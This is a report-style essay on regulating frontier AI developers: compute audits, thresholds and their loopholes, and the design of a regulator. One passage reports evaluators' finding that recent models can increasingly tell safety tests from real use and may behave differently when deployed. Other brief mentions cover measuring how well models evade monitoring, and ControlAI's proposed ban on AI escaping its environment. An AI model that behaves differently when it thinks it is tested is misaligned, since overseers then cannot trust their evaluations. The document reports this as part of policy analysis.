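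Small runs are the hardest to find. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes six days on 50,000 chips, about 3% of the fleet that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, so it would look like a slightly busier week in the usage data. Belfield describes a possible run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 that would need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses, and would be noticeable without an audit.

The cryptographic test protects secrets well, because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use. Detailed usage reports are more sensitive, because a rival could work out a company's training schedule from them, and inspectors would see how the company builds its clusters. Neither EU law nor any of the American laws and bills requires audits or chip tests of this kind. The European Commission can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but to evaluate the model, not to count the FLOP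 used to train it. Belfield would give companies a strong reason to accept audits by letting only those that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

### Evaluators inside the company

People who work inside a laboratory can learn what its chips are used for. They can read the training plans, follow test results during a run and see which models the staff already use.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent several months in 2026 investigating how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference. It notes that someone looking only at public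 models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but evidence from the unreleased models ruled this out.

The study also shows a drawback of this arrangement, because readers have its conclusion without much of the evidence. METR said that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, and Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. A law could require evaluators to give the regulator the full version, but evaluators would still know an industry's most valuable secrets, and some would later want jobs at rival laboratories.

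A few evaluators can't follow every project in a company of thousands, and those who share an office with engineers for a year may come to see things as the engineers do. Companies currently choose whether to admit evaluators. OpenAI has said it will admit them in some form, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Of the American bills, only the SAFE AI Act would give evaluators a right to be inside a company, and no EU rule puts them there throughout a training run.

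### Compute thresholds as a trigger

Legislators like compute thresholds because they can be applied before a model exists. Belfield concedes that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training, or even after release, when someone could already have stolen or misused the model. A threshold also exempts nearly everyone. Belfield expected rules for frontier training runs to apply to five to ten companies, each doing one or two such runs a year, and the paperwork to be a small part of each run's cost.

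Belfield noted that the argument assumes more computing will remain the main way to make models more capable, and that it weakens if the gains come from better algorithms instead. By the end of 2026 there was good evidence that better algorithms were producing a large share of the gains.

On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

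Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but the recommended lower threshold would also work against it. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold would bring more of its models under the rules than of theirs. One reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, California's law and the FRONTIER Act both start at 10^26, and the bill's figure could only be raised.

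#### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, models of the same ability need less compute, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides evidence of faster progress in training. It reports how well the company's models predict text before any further training. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, and the company reports its logarithm, called the pretraining loss. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A model at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

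In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about a year at the new one.

METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital, and other measures of ability did not speed up as much. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. A regulator using a compute threshold would detect the extra computing but not the research. Nobody outside the company can say how large each share is.

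#### Distillation, further training and use

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 parameters generates 10^12 tokens of worked answers. This takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating text needs only the forward pass. A student model with 10^11 parameters is then trained on those answers and on 5 × 10^12 tokens of ordinary text, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is a little over half the EU threshold, even counting the computing that generated the answers, as the Commission does. But the student has learned from a model that took many times more computing to train.

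Training after the main run is a different problem, because regulators can count it if they know about it. It can add a great deal to a model's abilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining. Transformer adds that, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. EU and Californian rules count later training toward a model's total compute, so a model can cross a threshold through many small updates, months after its main run. A duty to give notice of a "run" is poorly suited to this, and a quarterly report of each model's total compute would work better.

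Training thresholds don't count the computing used to run a model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can use more computing on each one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to these models. Egan and Heim left the computing used to run models out of their scheme, though the same cloud records would show it.

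These objections apply much more strongly to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than to thresholds in general. A lower threshold that only triggers a notice places little burden on a developer when it covers a harmless model, but it covers many more runs. If OpenAI could use all its chips for one run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four hours.

### Revenue, tested abilities, loss or a list

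A law can apply to the company instead of the model. Revenue and spending are already in audited accounts, and a company can't get below a revenue threshold by training more efficiently. The company's duties would cover every model it builds, including those it never sells. California and the FRONTIER Act both use such tests for their heavier duties. A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale.

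Tested abilities are closest to what a regulator cares about, but they are hard to measure precisely. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. If a law set the threshold at 24 hours, it would be unclear whether the law covered that model.

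The problem arises because the strongest models solve nearly all the tasks in the test. METR was still reporting it in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to METR's *Notes*, investigators who examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests also found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake, so a model that does well on a safety test may behave differently in use.

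OpenAI proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers would agree on a level that none would go beyond until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, and developers can track it while a model trains. Comparing losses between companies is awkward because each company uses its own test data and divides text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this by scoring one of its models on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A regulator could hold a secret set of test data for the same purpose.

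Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. He warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could create new risks of misbehaviour. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limits on loss would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss.

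The remaining option is a list that the regulator can amend. The European Commission has part of this power, since it can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier, and the Chinese scholars' model law would let its AI office decide which products need a permit. The regulator can add a distilled model, or one that became dangerous through later training, as soon as officials learn of it. Companies will contest being listed, as they have in Europe under the Digital Services Act, and a regulator without inspectors or evaluators will add models only after something has gone wrong.

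## A new agency or the existing regulators

Regulating AI developers involves reading their training notices, auditing their data centres and deciding what to do about the results. A government can create a new agency for this work, assign it to an office in an existing department, or keep the regulators it has and lend them experts.

### Where to put the authority

In a 2023 memo, SCSP, the private successor to the American advisory commission, compared options for where to house an AI authority. It assumed that governments should regulate AI by sector and outcome, and concentrate on uses with large consequences, good or bad. The authority would help departments decide which uses qualify and would review individual tools.

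| Location | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone agency | Keeps expertise and memory in one place, can adapt quickly, and catches matters that fall between departments | Expensive and slow to set up, hard to staff, and draws decisions away from sector experts |
| Office in an existing department | Cheaper, and can use the department's experts and legal powers | The department's older mission may narrow its view, and it is weak where another agency has authority |
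| Unit in the White House | Neutral among departments, and leaves rules to sector agencies | Cannot regulate directly, and has limited influence over independent agencies |

SCSP did not rank the three options. Its assumption that review starts from a system's intended use suits hiring tools and medical software better than large models, because such a review can't begin until someone has a use in mind.

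SCSP also compared ways to staff the authority. Permanent employees would have the fewest conflicts of interest but cost the most. Fellows on loan from companies and universities would bring current knowledge, but a developer might hesitate to submit a model to a team that included a rival's employee. Part-time contractors would be cheaper still, though there might not be enough of them. The authority could also rely on a federally funded research centre, an outside institution that works for the government on a long-term basis.

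*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, favours building on existing institutions. The federal testing institute, CAISI, would become the government's centre of technical expertise on AI risk, while sector agencies kept their own roles. The report estimates that CAISI would need $59.2 million a year, against the $10–20 million it received in fiscal 2025. Companies would continue to share information voluntarily, but officials would prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case that failed. This is the cheapest serious alternative to a regulator, but somebody must still decide when voluntary cooperation has failed, and Congress might then take years to supply any missing powers.

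### Two designs for a standalone agency

In May 2026 five fellows of a leadership programme at Dartmouth College proposed a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would let anyone develop AI without permission but require the agency's certificate before a system went into use. They borrowed the idea from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices.

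The certificate's conditions would depend on the system's risk. Consumer chatbots and writing assistants would mainly have to tell people they were dealing with AI and explain its limits. Tools for hiring, lending or housing would also need bias tests, a yearly independent audit, a human to make the final decision and a way for people to appeal. A Pre-Deployment Review Board of engineers, doctors, lawyers and ethicists would examine products for medical diagnosis, predictive policing or autonomous weapons.

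This scheme would do little about frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which American officials tested before its launch, would probably enter the lowest tier as a chatbot. An accident during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would fall outside the agency's remit. The board's role is also unclear, because one passage of the proposal has it evaluate every system before certification and another only the riskiest. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) counts 950 AI medical devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and August 2024. A board that reviewed every chatbot and scheduling assistant in the country would have far more to review.

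*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the American testing institute into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it on staggered terms, like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the companies it regulated would pay fees towards its budget.

The agency would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to explain in its application how it would shut down a dangerous system. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would also need a licence, and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. Cloud companies and data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second.

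That last threshold is so low that about 100 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Running at full speed, they would take just over three years to do the 10^25 operations that require a training licence. The 2023 US executive order on AI set its limit for computing clusters a thousand times higher. A low limit makes it harder to split a training run among many small sites, but it would also cover universities and ordinary businesses that will never train a frontier model.

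ControlAI's proposal would also ban some abilities in models of any size. No AI would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its intended environment or improve other AI systems. Leading developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so the last ban would stop something they do every day. A separate board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

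Both plans aim to protect the regulator from the sitting president, and Verma and colleagues compare their agency's independence to that of the central bank. Sunstein's constitutional doubt about independent commissions would apply to either design. ControlAI accepts in a footnote that Congress might choose to leave the institute in the Commerce Department, or move it to the energy or homeland security department. It advises against placing the institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on how they handle Americans' information would complicate their work with American companies.

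The two plans differ most on whether a government should regulate development. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) considers rules on the use of AI workable but doubts that any country can control its development. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, whereas training a model on rented computers looks from outside like weather forecasting. Koonin concedes that domestic oversight can still make companies within a country more transparent and accountable, which would be most of a national regulator's job. The largest training runs also leave traces in cloud bills and chip records that officials could require companies to disclose.

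### When does a model enter the market?

A drug company has to get the FDA's approval before it can market a medicine. The AI Now Institute, which examined the FDA as a possible model, attributes much of the agency's strength to this one requirement.

AI has no equally clear point at which to require approval. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, lets its engineers use an early version from April, gives 20 partners access in June, and sells the model to everyone in July. In August a software firm adapts it to summarise patients' records, and in October the developer releases an update.

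If a developer needs approval only before the sale in July, the regulator misses three months of use inside the company. Requiring approval before internal use may extend the law to any business that builds AI for itself, and AI Now points out that Walmart would then count as an AI company. Requiring it before training avoids both problems but needs a compute threshold. AI Now observed in 2024 that the American threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use, so it excluded every system people were using. The hospital software in August might already need FDA approval as a medical device. The October update raises the question of when a developer has to apply again.

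The FDA has started to deal with updates by approving some future changes to a medical device in advance, if the maker describes them in its first application. That works for a program that reads X-rays, because its purpose is known. Guha and colleagues compare approval standards to crash tests, which are useful because they imitate real crashes, and note that nobody can list all the uses of a general model when its developer finishes it. A licence could therefore hardly certify that such a model is "safe", but it could certify something narrower, for instance that the model can't guide a novice through making a pathogen.

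AI Now also describes a supply-chain approach, which gives each company in the chain different duties. In the example, the developer would give notice in January and test the model before April, and the software firm would be responsible for the hospital product. This seems more promising than a single checkpoint, and EU law already works roughly this way. It also means that more than one authority will be involved unless a new agency takes over the regulation of medical devices, credit and every other sector.

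### Choosing an agency is not choosing its tools

Guha and colleagues examined four tools that appear in most American proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. None of them works without skilled staff.

Disclosure rules may demand information that a developer can't collect, and officials need enough expertise to check what they receive. If a register's criteria don't track risk, it can fill up with harmless models while the riskiest developers stay off it. Licensing has the same problems and also requires officials to decide when to approve, renew and withdraw licences. Private auditors reduce the government's workload, but their independence needs protection. Guha and colleagues suggest paying auditors from a common pool, restricting the other services they can sell to the companies they audit, and creating an oversight board like the one that supervises the auditors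 of American listed companies.

The labels are also unreliable. A law that requires an audit, and requires officials to review it before release, in effect requires a licence even if it doesn't use the word. A dispute over whether to have "an AI agency" can therefore distract from the more important question of whether anyone can stop a model's release.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article, argues that licensing would require a dedicated agency and standards that would take months, if not years, to establish. A system for reporting accidents and near misses would require much less. Aviation and workplace safety regulators already run such systems, and Guha and colleagues recommend one for AI because it would show officials which risks were real before they wrote detailed rules. An existing department could start collecting reports while Congress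 debated licensing.

Sometimes the best way to reduce a risk from AI is to regulate something else. Guha and colleagues looked at a 2023 test in which chatbots told students how to obtain dangerous viruses, and found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers. That comparison is out of date, since models are far more capable now, but their other point holds up better. A person with a virus design still has to get the DNA, so inspecting laboratories that fill DNA orders without screening them might prevent more harm than a rule about chatbots.

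### The case for one agency

The first reason to build a single body is to concentrate expertise. The best-paid post under the American testing programme's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI advertised a job on its own evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares, according to Egan and colleagues. A government that can attract only a few such specialists gains little by spreading them across a dozen regulators. Critics can point out that a testing institute without new powers gathers experts just as well, but those experts then depend on developers for access.

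A single agency would also cover AI systems that don't belong to any one sector. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, describes a "many-hands problem", in which several actors share responsibility for managing a risk. Suppose one company trains a model, another turns it into an agent that books travel, and a hotel chain runs it. If the agent breaks into an airline's network, each company can blame the other two, and a transport regulator has no authority over the model's developer. A regulator with power over the model could investigate from the beginning. This argument supports a regulator of large models much more strongly than a regulator of all AI.

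A single agency would give companies and foreign governments one office to contact. Regulators working on the same case often can't share evidence, as European data protection authorities have found. At a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, asked for a law that would let regulators in different fields exchange confidential information. The Board described first-hand experience of the barriers (EDPB (2026)). A single agency would avoid many of these exchanges, but it would still need a similar law to work with competition or banking officials.

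Speed is a more doubtful advantage of a new agency. With permanent staff and clear powers, it could act on a dangerous model without first settling which department was responsible. But the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed that an existing department can also act quickly, and Congress could give that department a published standard for such decisions without creating a new agency.

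### The case against

Guha and colleagues found that at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI, and they advise against an AI "superregulator". If Congress created one, it would have to divide the work so that agencies didn't duplicate it. For example, if a bank's chatbot refused loans to women, the banking regulators, the consumer finance agency and the new body might all open cases. Supporters can avoid much of this overlap by limiting the agency to developers of the largest models, as the FRONTIER Act does, and leaving loans to regulators who understand lending. The broader Dartmouth plan would not avoid it, because it would certify credit and hiring tools that other agencies already police.

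A new agency would have less sector knowledge than existing regulators. It would know less about medicine than the FDA and less about discrimination at work than the employment regulator. It might also recruit the few AI specialists those agencies have managed to hire. The Justice Department's civil rights programme for AI listed one lawyer when it asked Congress for 24 full-time staff, so one resignation could have left it with no one. Secondments would ease this problem because specialists could return to their agencies after a year or two, but someone would have to do their work in the meantime.

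Critics on both the left and the right worry about regulatory capture. AI Now cites an estimate that companies' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. One FDA commissioner joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. ControlAI, by contrast, calls the FDA's fees a "proven approach". Fees may speed up drug reviews. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and a standard one took 10.1 months in 2018, but researchers found that the FDA was relying on weaker evidence.

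An AI evaluator would face a further conflict of interest, because it needs large amounts of computing and in the United States would probably rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all sell AI. Licensing can also protect established firms, because start-ups find the paperwork harder to afford. These are serious objections to fees and licences but weaker objections to a new agency, because an existing regulator such as the FDA can face the same problems. Public money, government-owned computers and a waiting period before officials join the industry would reduce the danger of industry influence in either kind of body, though a waiting period makes hiring harder.

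A new agency also takes time to set up. Spain's AI agency was still waiting for the power to impose fines three years after its creation. To reduce the delay, a government can start with an office in an existing department and make it independent later, though it may never do so.

### What happened to data protection authorities

Europe has long had single-purpose regulators of a technology. Every EU country has a data protection authority, and since 2018 all have enforced the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people at these authorities in all 27 countries in 2022 and 2023.

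Most of the authorities said they had too much work for too few staff. The law obliges them to handle every complaint, including trivial ones, and some had no time to start their own investigations. They struggled to compete with private employers for lawyers and IT specialists. In some countries, they received generalists through the civil service entrance competition and had to train them. FRA had found similar shortages of money and staff in 2010.

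More staff helped only partly. Between 2020 and 2024 the workforce of data protection authorities grew by more than a quarter in 14 countries, yet the authorities still reported a shortage of staff who understood new technology, according to PPC Land's *EDPB presses EU for data sharing law as AI complaints strain regulators* (2026). AI has since added to the workload. The supervisor for the EU's own institutions received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the increase to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.

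Enforcement varies widely between countries. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts over 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €2.8 billion of that. In 2022 the Dutch authority received 13,133 complaints and ordered 17 corrective measures, while Spain's received 15,128 and ordered 774. Different ways of settling cases may explain some of this 45-fold gap in corrective measures, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

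An AI regulator will need good litigators as well as good engineers, because courts can annul large fines. PPC Land reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the authority had imposed it almost automatically, without properly assessing fault. Nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that authorities had announced by 2026 were annulled or under challenge.

There is less evidence on regulatory capture. A few of FRA's interviewees worried that a ministry approves their budget and runs large databases they supervise. FRA recommends giving each authority its own line in the state budget. Poland's AI commission has a similar problem, because the ministry that promotes AI employs the commission's staff.

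The comparison with data protection authorities has limits, because almost every business in Europe handles personal data, while only about a dozen companies train the largest models. An agency that certified every chatbot and hiring tool could expect a caseload like those authorities', but one that regulated only frontier developers could avoid it, as long as the law doesn't require it to answer every complaint from the public.

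### Why a copy may not work

Foreign bodies often rely on powers that belong to a larger institution. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the European AI Office a "quasi-agency" because it has the tasks of an agency but not the legal autonomy. The power to fine belongs to the European Commission. A country that copied the Office's six units into a ministry without such powers would have a policy department rather than a regulator.

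The FDA is hard to copy even in the United States. For decades, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which made drug companies less likely to challenge the FDA. The Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024. In 2022, it had also held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. AI Now therefore advises Congress to say explicitly in any AI statute that the new agency may interpret the statute's terms, but warns that a court could still find that Congress had delegated too much power.

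Britain's testing institute was due to receive $88 million for fiscal 2026, several times what CAISI had received the year before. CAISI still tested the leading models, largely because their developers are American and have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Another government that gave its testing body a similar budget could not count on the same cooperation.

Of a regulator's powers, licensing depends most on how many developers are based in the country. Egan and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at 74.4%. A training licence like ControlAI's would give the US government control over most frontier runs, but a country where nobody trains such models would have nothing to license. It could instead set conditions for selling a model, as the EU does. The EU can insist on its conditions because few companies want to lose a market of about 450 million people,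 but a developer might simply leave a small country that made similar demands. A small country would do better to ask for copies of the documents that developers already prepare for the EU, since providing them would take hardly any extra work.
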